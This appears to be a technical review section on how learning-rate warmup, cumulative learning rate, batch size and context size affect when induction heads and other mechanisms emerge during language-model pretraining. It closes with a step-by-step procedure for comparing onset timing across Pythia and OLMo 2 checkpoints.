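Pythia's public checkpoints after step 0 and before step 2,000, which make it so useful for dating early changes, all fall inside warmup. The preference for correct word forms begins to develop at about step 48, when the learning rate is 3.4 percent of its peak. He and colleagues found that by step 512, when the learning rate is 36 percent of its peak, the internal states of Pythia-6.9B already encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The reorganisation of Pythia's readout that they describe spans the end of warmup.

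Induction heads may form just after warmup. If they emerge at 1 to 2 percent of training, they would appear between steps 1,430 and 2,860 in a run with Pythia's schedule. Warmup could still delay them, because the weights have moved less by then than the step count suggests.

### Cumulative learning rate as a third measure

The cumulative learning rate is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. It offers a third way to measure progress, alongside steps and tokens. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero to $\eta_{\text{peak}}$ over W steps and then stays there, the sum after s steps is approximately

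$$\Lambda(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i \approx \begin{cases}\eta_{\text{peak}}\,\dfrac{s^2}{2W}, & s \le W,\\[2mm] \eta_{\text{peak}}\left(s - \dfrac{W}{2}\right), & s > W.\end{cases}$$

Dividing by $\eta_{\text{peak}}$ gives the number of steps at the peak learning rate that would add up to the same total. For example, an event at step 500 in Pythia comes after the equivalent of 500² / (2 × 1,430), or about 87, steps at the peak rate.

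Suppose two other runs have the same peak learning rate as Pythia but warm up over 2,000 and 5,000 steps. The table shows when each would reach the same cumulative learning rate. It ignores decay, which is negligible in Pythia's first 10,000 steps.

| Step in Pythia | Peak-sized steps behind it | Equivalent step, W = 2,000 | Equivalent step, W = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.8 | 57 | 90 |
| 500 | 87 | 591 | 935 |
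| 1,430 | 715 | 1,691 | 2,674 |
| 3,000 | 2,285 | 3,285 | 4,780 |
| 10,000 | 9,285 | 10,285 | 11,785 |

While both runs are still warming up, the equivalent step is proportional to the square root of the warmup length W. An event during Pythia's warmup would come 18 percent later with a 2,000-step warmup and 87 percent later with a 5,000-step one. Once both warmups have ended, the delay is half the difference between their lengths. With W = 5,000, the delay is 1,785 steps, which is 45 percent for an onset at Pythia's step 4,000 and 18 percent for one at step 10,000.

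If a developer sets warmup as a share of the run, the planned length of the run can also shift the step at which an early change begins. With the same 1 percent warmup, a run four times as long as Pythia's would warm up over 5,720 steps and would take 1,000 steps to reach the summed learning rate that Pythia reaches at step 500. The longer run would seem to develop more slowly from the start, even with every other setting the same.

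Warmup can also make two families differ by more than batch size alone could explain under the critical-batch-size formula. Suppose the run with a 5,000-step warmup uses batches of 4.2 million tokens, twice Pythia's size, and the larger batch doesn't make each step any more effective. It reaches the same cumulative learning rate as Pythia's step 500 at step 935, after 3.9 billion tokens against Pythia's 1.05 billion. Batch size could explain a factor of at most 2, but the tokens differ by a factor of 3.7. The large-batch run also takes more steps, which shouldn't happen under the formula if the runs are well tuned and differ only in batch size. So when a large-batch family is later in both steps and tokens, a longer warmup is one of the first explanations to check.

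These dates are based on the hypothesis that an onset occurs at a fixed cumulative learning rate. There is reason to doubt that this holds between model families. Developers usually give larger models lower peak learning rates, so equal numbers of peak-sized steps may not add up to equal cumulative learning rates. Even equal cumulative learning rates may not move the weights equally far in a useful direction, because noisy updates partly cancel out.

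The effect of a learning rate also depends on the size of the weights. Kosson and colleagues explain that, for weights whose overall scale doesn't affect the model's output, doubling the scale halves the change in direction from an Adam step. Some developers also use a parameterization that sets each layer's learning rate according to its width, so a single published learning rate doesn't describe how quickly every layer moves.

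### Predicting the loss from the cumulative learning rate

Several studies have used the cumulative learning rate to predict loss curves. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) starts from a curve that depends on this sum, including the part accumulated during warmup. It then subtracts a term for the extra fall in loss when the learning rate decays. In comparisons of runs at equal sums, this extra fall was roughly proportional to the drop in the learning rate.

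*Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the same law to a single group of weights, replacing the optimizer's learning rate with an "effective" one for that group. Loss then depends on the sum of this rate over training, an "effective optimization-time coordinate", instead of the step number. An effective learning rate could in principle correct for differences in weight size, but the paper fits loss within one training project and doesn't test onsets across model families.

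*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses runs with a constant learning rate to predict the loss under various schedules, for models trained on CIFAR-5M, a set of small images. A single fitted parameter worked across schedules, model sizes and training lengths. However, all the schedules in a comparison had the same peak learning rate, while public model families often use different peaks.

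These studies cover decay in more detail than warmup. Topollai and Choromanska tested warmup directly by training small language models with many combinations of peak learning rate and warmup length, holding the rate constant after warmup. At high peak rates, a run with a long warmup could be worse early on than one with a short warmup but better later, even when both trained stably. The cumulative learning rate alone cannot explain this reversal, because at any given step it is lower in the run with the longer warmup.

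Their explanation is that different directions in the loss respond differently to the learning rate. In a direction with curvature h, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining loss by

$$|1-\eta h|^2.$$

In a nearly flat direction, with ηh = 0.02 at the peak, a peak-sized step removes 4 percent of the loss and a half-sized step removes 2 percent, so progress is proportional to the sum of the learning rates. In a sharply curved direction, with ηh = 1.9, a peak-sized step overshoots so far that 81 percent of the loss remains, while a half-sized step leaves 0.25 percent. Small warmup steps can therefore remove an error that peak-sized steps would remove only slowly.

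To capture both effects, Topollai and Choromanska fit the loss after T steps as

$$L(W,T) = L_\infty + A\tau^{-p} + K\tau^{-q}(W+w_0)^{-s}, \qquad \tau = T-\frac{W}{2}.$$

Here τ is the number of peak-sized steps, $w_0$ is a small constant, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each model size and peak learning rate. The first term after $L_\infty$ depends only on the cumulative learning rate. The last term also depends on W, so two runs with the same cumulative learning rate can have different losses. The formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation in loss for the typical combination of model size and peak learning rate.

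This lasting benefit matters most at high peak learning rates. At low ones, little or no warmup was often best. Kalra and Barkeshli likewise found that, once training was safely stable, the peak learning rate affected final performance far more than warmup length did. Cumulative learning rate is therefore a plausible way to compare early progress at moderate learning rates, but less reliable when the peak is close to the limit of stability.

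### Changing warmup in a 31-million-parameter model

He and colleagues directly tested how warmup and learning rate affect when a change happens inside a model. They trained four Pythia-style models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights, each on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data in the original order. In three runs, they multiplied the readout's learning rate by 0.25, 1 or 4 and left the rest of the model unchanged. In the fourth, they kept the multiplier at 1 but halved warmup from 1,430 steps to 715.

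As in their analysis of the public Pythia models, they split the readout into components and recorded the checkpoint at which each component was largest. The table gives the median of these peak steps and the "turnover step", the checkpoint at which component sizes had changed most since the previous checkpoint.

| Run | Warmup (steps) | Median peak step | Turnover step | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
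| Readout rate × 0.25 | 1,430 | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Baseline | 1,430 | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Readout rate × 4 | 1,430 | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |
| Shorter warmup | 715 | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

A faster readout developed earlier, while halving the warmup changed neither date. The multiplier also affected when the model's predictions caught up with its internal states. He and colleagues tested how well each model identified whether the next token was common or rare, and compared its predictions with those of a classifier trained on its internal states. The classifier's early lead disappeared by step 1,024 in every run except the one with the slowest readout, where it lasted until step 2,048. Dating this ability from the models' predictions would therefore give different results for models whose final losses differ by less than 0.06.

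The median peak steps are consistent with the readout's components peaking at a fixed cumulative learning rate. All the peaks fall inside warmup, where the cumulative learning rate grows with the square of the step number. Multiplying the learning rate by four should therefore halve the peak step, and dividing it by four should double it. This predicts peaks at steps 128, 64 and 32, which match the observed medians. If the peak step were inversely proportional to the learning-rate multiplier, the slow and fast runs would have peaked at about steps 256 and 16.

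The same calculation predicts that halving the warmup would move the peak from step 64 to about step 45, and the turnover to step 724. On a logarithmic scale, step 45 is midway between the checkpoints at steps 32 and 64, and step 724 is midway between those at 512 and 1,024, so the experiment could easily miss either shift. The unchanged dates therefore show only that any effect of warmup was too small to move the medians by a whole checkpoint.

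Other measurements suggest that the shorter warmup sped up early development. At step 1,024, the loss was 0.52 lower than in the baseline run. Of the components, 44 percent rose early and then decayed, compared with 22 percent in the baseline, although this classification is sensitive to the thresholds chosen. The classifier's early lead over the model's predictions was also smaller. All three differences are in the same direction as those caused by a faster readout.

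A fifth run could provide a clearer test. He and colleagues also trained a model with a warmup of 5,720 steps but left it out of the comparison because training stopped at step 4,769, before the learning rate reached its maximum. The early stop doesn't matter for components that peak within the first few hundred steps. This warmup is four times as long as the baseline's, so under the cumulative-learning-rate hypothesis the median peak should come at step 128, one checkpoint later than in the baseline. The checkpoints are public, so other researchers can check this prediction without training a new model.

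The experiment has other limits. Each condition had only one training run, and analysing that run with three different random seeds cannot show how much the dates would vary between training runs. The median peak also depends on how finely the analysis divides the readout. The readout holds about 42 percent of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B, so changing its learning rate may have a larger effect than in a larger model. The experiment also did not measure induction heads or other mechanisms in the attention layers.

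### Scaling the learning rate with batch size

Developers often change the learning rate when they change the batch size, so the two effects are hard to separate. The usual rule for SGD is linear scaling, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor κ as the batch size. The larger batch divides the variance of the gradient by κ, and the higher learning rate restores the original amount of noise per token. Each step then covers κ times as much text and moves the weights κ times as far along the average gradient.

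Adam needs a different rule because it already divides its updates by the typical size of the gradient. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, illustrate this with a constant true gradient $\bar g$ and random noise of size σ that is much larger. An update is then roughly η/σ times the batch gradient. After k steps, the weights have moved on average by

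$$\frac{k\eta}{\sigma}\,\bar g$$

against the gradient, with a random spread whose variance is $k\eta^2$. Multiplying the batch size by κ divides σ by √κ. If the developer also multiplies η by √κ, the run needs only k/κ steps to produce the same average movement and the same spread. The number of tokens stays the same.

The general theorem also implies that, under the square-root rule, step k of the small-batch run corresponds to step k/κ of the large-batch run. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a rule consistent with this one by a different, heuristic argument. Merrill and colleagues cite the theorem as the reason for using the square-root rule in their ramped OLMo run.

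For the theorem to apply, the developer must adjust not only the learning rate but also ε, β₁ and β₂. The last two control how long earlier gradients affect Adam's updates. For a batch four times as large, β₁ would change from 0.9 to 0.6 and β₂ from 0.95 to 0.8. Developers don't always make these changes. Pythia and the GPT-2 runs by Kosson and colleagues both use 0.9 and 0.95, although Pythia's batch is more than four times as large. If β₂ is very close to 1, v may adapt too slowly to changes in noise. McCandlish and colleagues give this as a reason why the best learning rate under Adam may grow faster than the square root of the batch size, but at most in proportion to the batch size.

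The theorem is also least reliable at the start of training, when many onsets occur. It assumes that noise dominates the gradient, but Kosson and colleagues found that the signal is strong relative to the noise early on. For Adam, the theorem also applies only after an initial phase, and the two runs must be in equivalent states when that phase ends. Malladi and colleagues found that the rule worked in practice without such a phase. In their language experiments, small and large batches gave similar prediction quality, but this doesn't show that individual mechanisms formed after the same number of tokens.

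The table shows how much the choice of learning rate could matter. It assumes a batch four times as large, a constant learning rate, and an onset that occurs after the weights have moved a fixed average distance. Each entry gives the large-batch run's onset as a multiple of the small-batch run's. Movement per step is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch size when noise dominates, and depends on the learning rate alone when the signal dominates.

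| Learning rate in the large-batch run | Steps, noisy gradient | Tokens, noisy gradient | Steps, clear gradient | Tokens, clear gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Doubled (square-root rule) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Quadrupled (linear rule) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

With the same fourfold change in batch size, the onset could come after anywhere from half to four times as many tokens. Half as many tokens would be possible only if training remained stable at the higher learning rate, and would suggest that the small-batch run's learning rate was too low. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only the batch sizes.

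Warmup also changes the result when the onset occurs while the learning rate is still rising. Suppose gradients are noisy and the large-batch run follows the square-root rule. If both runs warm up over the same number of tokens, the large-batch run takes a quarter as many warmup steps, and the onset comes after the same amount of text in both. If both instead warm up over the same number of steps, the large-batch run's learning rate rises more slowly per token, and its onset comes after twice as much text as in the small-batch run.

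## Controlled runs: how batch size shifts the onset of a mechanism

In theory, a larger batch moves a mechanism's onset to an earlier step but a later token count. To measure this shift for a particular mechanism, researchers have to train models that differ only in batch size. Aoyama and colleagues did this for induction heads and fitted an equation that predicts their onset from batch size and context size. There is much less evidence on how batch size shifts the onset of other mechanisms and abilities.

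### The training runs

In most of their runs, Aoyama and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 50 million parameters and two layers, the fewest in which induction heads normally form. In one series, they kept the context size at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences. In another, they kept the batch at 16 sequences and varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, in seven configurations each. They trained every model on 1 billion tokens of English web text and saved 30 checkpoints of each.

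Aoyama and colleagues dated each onset by the first knot in a three-segment fit to the prefix-matching score. In both series, every increase in batch or context size brought the onset to an earlier step. When onset was measured in tokens instead of steps, the order reversed, and models with the smallest batches and contexts reached it first. Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never developed induction heads, so the researchers left them out of the fit. They added six public Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which brought the total to 35.

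### The fitted law

The fit gives the onset in updates as

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where B is the number of sequences per batch (not tokens) and C is the number of tokens per sequence. Multiplying by the tokens per update, BC, gives the onset in tokens:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

In the first equation the exponent of B is −0.37. An exponent of 0 would mean that batch size has no effect on the step at which induction heads appear, and −1 would mean that doubling the batch halves the number of steps and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. At −0.37, doubling the batch reduces the steps by 23 percent and increases the tokens by 55 percent. Steps therefore align these onsets better than tokens, but a sizeable difference remains. If one run had four times as many sequences per batch as another and the same context size, the onsets would differ by a factor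 of 1.7 in steps and 2.4 in tokens. Pythia's batches also hold four times as many tokens as Open-GPT2's, but they have twice as many sequences and twice the context size, so the law predicts that the onsets in these two families differ by a factor of about 2 in both steps and tokens.

When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the equation, the exponent on size was close to zero, and they concluded that the onset does not depend on size. But the exponent's 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.125, so a hundredfold increase in size could still move the onset by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.

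### Why batch and context size count differently

B and C have different exponents in the fitted law, so the onset depends on more than the number of tokens per update. Under this law, induction heads form 29 percent earlier with a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens than with a batch of 64 sequences of 256 tokens, although both batches contain 16,384 tokens. Because the tokens per update are equal, the difference is 29 percent whether training is measured in updates or in tokens.

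The likely reason is that longer sequences contain more repeated pairs of tokens, which induction heads use to make predictions. Aoyama and colleagues found that in 64-token sequences of their web text, about 17 percent of tokens had already occurred in the sequence, and about 7 percent of those were followed by the same token as before. In 1,024-token sequences, the figures were 46 and 14 percent. A batch of 1,024-token sequences therefore contains roughly five times as many repeated pairs as a batch of 64-token sequences with the same total number of tokens.

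A separate test gives only weak evidence on this point. Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and its onset tended to come earlier, but the change in onset was not significant (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). The p-value implies that the test had only about seven conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

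Among the runs used in the fit, the context series also covered a lower range of tokens per update (512 to 32,768) than the batch series (4,096 to 524,288). In theory, extra tokens help less as batches grow, so the context series would show a stronger effect even if repeated pairs made no difference.

### What the repeated runs show

Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the configurations with two more random seeds. They list the average onsets as values such as 3.507, which agree with the law only if they are base-10 logarithms of the number of steps. The table shows them in steps and tokens, alongside the law's predictions.

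| Sequences per batch | Context size | Tokens per update | Measured onset (steps) | Measured onset (tokens) | Predicted onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 6,730 | 28 million | 6,820 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 3,210 | 53 million | 2,900 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 2,870 | 94 million | 1,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 131,072 | 970 | 127 million | 1,350 |
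| 512 | 1,024 | 524,288 | 813 | 426 million | 809 |

The measured onsets differ from the predictions by up to about 50 percent. The largest error is at a context of 2,048 tokens. Doubling the context from 1,024 tokens should have reduced the steps by 35 percent, but it reduced them by only 11 percent. This matters because many public models use contexts of at least 2,048 tokens.

In another series, with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the onset may even have come later at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the relevant earlier token is harder to find in a long context. They have not tested this explanation, but they warn that the law may apply only to contexts short enough that this difficulty is minor.

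The effect of batch size also seems to weaken as batches grow. Going from 16 to 128 sequences reduced the number of steps by 70 percent, while going from 128 to 512 reduced it by only 16 percent. The corresponding exponents are −0.58 and −0.13. Aoyama and colleagues likewise report little change beyond 128 sequences. They suggest that the gradient is already accurate enough at that point that more sequences add little, as critical batch size theory predicts.

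The checkpoints are too far apart to confirm this. After the first 100 million tokens, Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 100 million. With 128 sequences per batch, the measured onset lies between the checkpoints at steps 763 and 1,526, and with 512 it lies between those at steps 763 and 954. Where the onset falls within each interval depends on the fitted lines. If the onsets could fall anywhere in these intervals, the exponent between the two batch sizes could be anything from −0.5 to slightly above zero. The three seeds agree closely, but they share a checkpoint schedule, so their agreement doesn't remove this uncertainty.

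The effect across the whole range of batch sizes is better established. The onset with 16 sequences lies between steps 3,052 and 3,662, so the exponent from 16 to 512 sequences is between −0.34 and −0.45.

### Comparison with critical-batch-size theory

Under the theory, an exponent of −0.37 corresponds to a batch about 1.7 times the critical size. That exponent can only be an average, because the theoretical exponent changes with batch size. Fitting the theoretical formula for steps, $S = S_{\min}(1 + B_c/B)$, to the onsets with 16 and 512 sequences is more informative. The fit gives a critical batch size of about 54 sequences, or 55,000 tokens, and a minimum of about 735 steps. For 128 sequences, the formula predicts an onset at step 1,045, which is closer to the measured 970 than the law's prediction of 1,350.

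A critical batch size of 55,000 tokens is far below the earlier loss-based estimate of 1.9 million for an onset at 2 billion tokens. This may be partly because these onsets come much earlier in training, when the critical batch size is smaller. If the low value also holds for public model families, batches of 0.5 million tokens or more are far above it, and induction heads should appear after a similar number of steps in each family.

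The two equations give different predictions for such large batches. For Pythia's batch and context size, the law predicts an onset at about step 410, while the formula predicts one at about step 750 if context size is ignored. Doubling Pythia's batch would reduce the steps before onset by 23 percent under the law but by only about 1 percent under the formula. Further runs with batches of several million tokens could show which prediction is more accurate.

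### Other measures of the same mechanism

Aoyama and colleagues repeated the fit with three other measures. One, logit attribution, is how much a head's output contributes to the model's score for the correct token. The other two are the average rank of the correct token and the proportion of top guesses that are correct, both computed for the whole model on repeated random sequences.

| Measure | Exponent of batch size | Exponent of context size |
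|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | −0.37 | −0.62 |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| Average rank of the correct token | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Recall accuracy | −0.59 | −0.80 |

Whether onsets align better in steps or in tokens therefore depends on the measure. Steps are better for the prefix-matching score, tokens are slightly better for recall accuracy, and the two are almost equal for average rank. Recall accuracy begins to rise later than the other measures, which fits the theoretical expectation that later onsets align better in tokens.

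Recall accuracy can also hide an onset. Judging by accuracy, the model trained with 512 sequences per batch appeared to have failed to learn the task, but the average rank of the correct token improved abruptly. This model trained for only 1,907 steps, so training may have ended before the correct token could become its top guess.

A fixed threshold on the prefix-matching score can also be misleading. Runs with larger batches had lower scores after 1 billion tokens. The run with batches of 512 sequences ended at 2.3 times its onset step, while the run with batches of 16 ended at 19 times its onset step. A high threshold could therefore result in a late onset date for induction heads in the large-batch run, or none at all, even though the score had clearly begun to rise.

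### Learning rate and schedule

Aoyama and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0005 for every batch size, so the exponent of −0.37 applies when only the batch size changes. Developers often raise the learning rate along with it. If they raise it by the square root of the increase in batch size, the usual rule for Adam, and if the onset at a given batch size always comes after the same cumulative learning rate, the exponent would be −0.87 and tokens would become the better axis. This calculation is probably too simple, but it shows that the law needs to be checked before it is applied to families with different learning rates.

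The schedule has smaller effects. Every run trained on the same number of tokens, so warmup, which took 1 percent of the steps, always covered 10 million tokens. If progress follows the cumulative learning rate, this warmup delays any onset that comes after it by about 5 million tokens. At a context of 1,024, that is nearly 10 percent of the onset's token count with 16 sequences per batch, but only about 1 percent with 512 sequences per batch.

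Learning-rate decay slows the large-batch runs more than the small-batch runs. With a batch of 512 sequences, the onset comes 43 percent of the way through training. If the cosine schedule ends at zero, the learning rate has by then fallen to about 62 percent of its peak. Counting progress in equivalent steps at the peak learning rate changes the exponent between 128 and 512 sequences from −0.13 to −0.20, but hardly changes the exponent between 16 and 512. Some of the apparent levelling off may therefore come from the schedule.

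### How well the law predicts new runs

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and measured onsets in tokens. This overstates the fit, because both onsets are multiples of the tokens per update, BC, which varies by a factor of about 4,000. A rule that placed every onset in the table above at the same step would still predict token counts that correlate at 0.98 with the measured ones on a logarithmic scale, even though the true step numbers differ by a factor of 25.

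Cross-validation on the onset step is a fairer test of the law. Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to 28 models and used it to predict the other seven. Across the five held-out groups, the law explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation in the onset step, averaging 85 percent. These figures may still be too high because, unless all six Pythia models fell into the same group, the law had already been fitted to some Pythia models when it predicted others with the same batch and context size.

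The Pythia models are also the only ones with more than about 0.5 million tokens per update. They all use the same batch and context size, so comparing them does not reveal how onsets change above that level. They differ from the GPT-2 models in other ways, including their training text, the Pile. In 1,024-token sequences from the Pile, 54 percent of repeated tokens are followed by the same token as before, compared with 14 percent in the web text used for the GPT-2 models. If this extra repetition makes induction heads form earlier, the fit would attribute some of that effect to Pythia's larger batch and context.

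### Syntactic attention and reading times

In an earlier study, Aoyama and Wilcox found that the onset of induction heads depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens. They trained small GPT-2 models with several batch sizes and compared them with Pythia. Using a threshold rule, they dated induction heads to about 64 million tokens (about step 15,600) in a two-layer model with 4 sequences per batch, and to about 2 billion tokens (about step 950) in Pythia. Induction heads therefore appeared about 16 times later in steps in the small-batch model, but about 31 times earlier in tokens.

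The later law predicts onsets at about 20 million and 860 million tokens for these two configurations. The measured onsets came at two to three times as many tokens, as expected if the score crosses the threshold well after it begins to rise. The law predicts that Pythia needs 43 times as many tokens as the small-batch model, which is close to the measured factor of 31 given that many early checkpoints are a factor of two apart.

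Aoyama and Wilcox also studied syntactic attention, in which attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. For each type of relation, they took the best head and measured how often its strongest attention link matched the grammatical one. In the model with 4 sequences per batch, this score rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens, or roughly steps 3,900 to 15,600. In Pythia, it rose at around 512 million tokens, or about step 244. As before, the small-batch model needed more steps but fewer tokens to reach the rise.

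The models in this comparison also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of batch size. Aoyama and Wilcox found that changing the batch size moved the onsets in their own GPT-2 models, but they did not fit an exponent, so it is unclear whether syntactic attention is as sensitive to batch size as induction heads are.

Oh and Schuler found that the Pythia models' predictions matched human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training, and less well after that. All the Pythia models have the same batch size, so comparing them cannot show whether the peak depends on tokens or steps. In three of the four reading datasets that Aoyama and Wilcox used, the peak came close to the onset of the specialised attention heads, which in the small-batch GPT-2 models was far earlier than 2 billion tokens. The evidence that these heads cause the later decline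 is mixed, but the 2-billion-token figure does not apply to models with much smaller batches.

### Learning facts

Facts may respond to batch size differently, because a model can forget a fact between mentions. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued training OLMo-7B from a checkpoint at about 500 billion tokens, using either its original batch size of 2,048 sequences or a batch size of 128. During training they inserted passages about invented people and events, such as a government of Mars, and measured how the probability of key phrases changed.

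With the smaller batch, each exposure to a passage raised the probability more, but the model forgot it faster. Chang and colleagues estimated how many tokens of further training would erase the gain completely, and the number was dozens of times lower with the smaller batch. The larger initial gain is unsurprising, because one passage makes up a larger share of a small batch. The small-batch run also makes 16 times as many updates over the same amount of text, nearly all of them on unrelated text.

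Facts that appear only rarely in the training text could show the opposite pattern from induction heads. A small-batch model might forget each mention of such a fact before the next one, while a large-batch model gradually accumulates them. The large-batch model would then learn the fact after fewer tokens, and the small-batch model might never learn it. Common facts need not behave this way, because they recur before the model forgets them.

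The experiment does not test this prediction directly, because it measured how well models retained facts in the middle of training, not the point at which they first learned them. It also compared only two batch sizes. Chang and colleagues seem to have kept the original learning rate when they reduced the batch. The square-root rule would have reduced the learning rate to a quarter, which would probably have weakened both the initial gain and the forgetting.

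*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) studied how models generalise from new facts. The researchers continued training Pythia-160M from step 50,000, adding sentences that gave invented things invented properties. Some of these things shared many properties and so formed categories. The model became most confident about the facts it had seen, less confident when extending a property to another member of the same category, and least confident when extending it to a different category.

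Their main runs used only 32 sequences per batch. The same ordering appeared in a comparison with Pythia's original batch size of 1,024, but the probabilities themselves are not comparable between the two batch sizes. Experiments that add facts to training generally have this difficulty, because changing the batch size also changes something else. If researchers add the same number of sentences to a larger batch, the facts make up a smaller share of it. If they keep the share constant, the model sees more copies of each fact per update.

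### N-gram phases

There is less evidence on how batch size affects the timing of broader changes in a model's predictions. Michaelov and colleagues compared models' predictions with n-gram probabilities, which estimate the next word from the previous few words. Early in training, the predictions were most closely related to how common each word is. Later they followed the frequencies of word pairs, and then of longer sequences of up to five words.

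These phases came in the same order in Pythia and Open-GPT2, although Pythia processes four times as many tokens per update, so the order seems robust. But the two families also differ in training text and tokenizers, so the comparison cannot show how far batch size moves each phase.

The Parc models, which include a transformer and two other architectures, are a partial control because they were all trained on the same text in the same order with the same batch size. From step 80 onwards, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint, which suggests that architecture has little effect on the timing of the phases. Michaelov and colleagues did not train matching models with a different batch size, so it is unknown whether the phases align better in steps or in tokens.

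## Checking a timing claim on both axes

Most published claims about timing compare models that different developers trained in different ways, so no controlled run exists to test them. A reader can still use public checkpoints, the developers' configuration files and some arithmetic to work out how much a claim depends on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. Only the last stage of this check requires new training runs.

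Two events in one run come in the same order whether they are measured in steps or tokens, because both counts only increase. This holds even if the batch size changes between the events. The order of events across models is also the same on both axes if the models share one constant batch size. A claim needs checking on both axes if it compares the timing of events in model families with different numbers of tokens per step.

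### The procedure

1. State each onset as an interval between the last checkpoint without the behaviour and the first one with it. Report the measure, the rule for dating the onset and the exact name of each downloaded model.
2. Convert both ends of each interval to tokens. Report the number of sequences per batch and the context size separately, along with any batch increases before the onset.
3. Compare the families on each axis. One family comes first only if its interval ends before the other's begins. If the intervals overlap, report the order on that axis as unresolved.
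4. Ask whether batch size alone could explain the result. If the order reverses, report the critical batch size that this explanation would require.
5. Locate each onset relative to warmup and to any batch increase. Report the learning rate at the onset as a share of its peak, and the distance in tokens to the nearest batch increase.
6. If the claim still matters, train small models with matched batch size, context size and warmup. Report the number of runs per condition and the spacing of their checkpoints.

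For the fourth stage, suppose that family 2 has the larger batches. A difference in batch size alone keeps both the step ratio $S_1/S_2$ and the token ratio $E_2/E_1$ between 1 and $B_2/B_1$. The product of the two ratios is $B_2/B_1$, so if the order reverses and both are above 1, neither can exceed $B_2/B_1$. Batch size alone could therefore account for a reversal of any size between two runs with constant batches.

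If one family comes first on both axes, one of the two ratios is below 1, which the theory rules out for well-tuned runs that differ only in batch size. Something other than batch size must then separate the families, so agreement between the axes is a stronger result than disagreement.

For a reversal, the remaining question is whether the required critical batch size is plausible. With $R = E_2/E_1$, it is

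$$B_c = \frac{B_2 - R\,B_1}{R - 1}.$$

A researcher can compare this figure with measured values for the same part of training. If the onsets are wide intervals, R and $B_c$ are also ranges.

The controls in the sixth stage, small models trained on each family's text with the same batch size, context size and warmup, show whether the difference remains. If it disappears, varying one setting at a time shows which one caused it. Runs with different batch sizes cannot have the same warmup in both steps and tokens, so the researcher has to train one version with warmup matched in steps and another with it matched in tokens.

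Such runs take little compute when the onset is early. He et al. estimate that each of their 31-million-parameter models took about 21 hours to process 10 billion tokens on one A40, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, 4 billion tokens would take under nine hours.

### Induction heads in Pythia and OLMo 2

The fitted law for induction heads is a useful test case because it predicts that Pythia and OLMo 2 7B form them in opposite orders on the two axes. The table applies the law to the models' batch and context sizes. The OLMo 2 figures assume batches of 1,024 sequences for the 7B model and 512 for the 1B, which are worth confirming in the Allen Institute's report. The checkpoint names also offer a quick check on the 7B batch size. At 4,194,304 tokens per step, the label for step 928,000 should give about 3,892 billion tokens.

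| | Pythia | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences per batch | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Context size | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Tokens per step | 2.10 million | 4.19 million | 2.10 million |
| Predicted onset in steps | 391 | 254 | 329 |
| Predicted onset in tokens | 0.82 billion | 1.07 billion | 0.69 billion |

OLMo 2 7B should develop induction heads after 35 percent fewer steps than Pythia, but Pythia should develop them after 23 percent fewer tokens. These figures use the published exponents, which are rounded to two decimal places. With less rounding, Pythia's estimated onset moves to about step 410, so the second and third digits of the onset step are not very reliable.

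The public checkpoints cannot show this reversal, even if the law is exactly right. Pythia's predicted onset falls between its checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. For OLMo 2 7B, it falls between steps 150 and 600, the closest checkpoints that He and colleagues used. In steps, the Pythia interval lies entirely inside the OLMo interval. The intervals also overlap in tokens, running from 0.54 to 1.07 billion for Pythia and from 0.63 to 2.52 billion for OLMo 2 7B. Comparing only the first checkpoints with induction heads, at steps 512 and 600, would put Pythia first on both axes.

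The same checkpoints could still test the law. The law predicts that OLMo 2 7B has no induction heads at step 150 and has begun to form them by step 600. The critical-batch-size formula fitted to the controlled runs predicts a later onset, at about step 745, between the checkpoints at steps 700 and 850. If the prefix-matching score is still flat at step 700, the law has failed for this model. This opportunity is new, since Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only public family with early enough checkpoints, noting that the first OLMo's earliest trained checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens.

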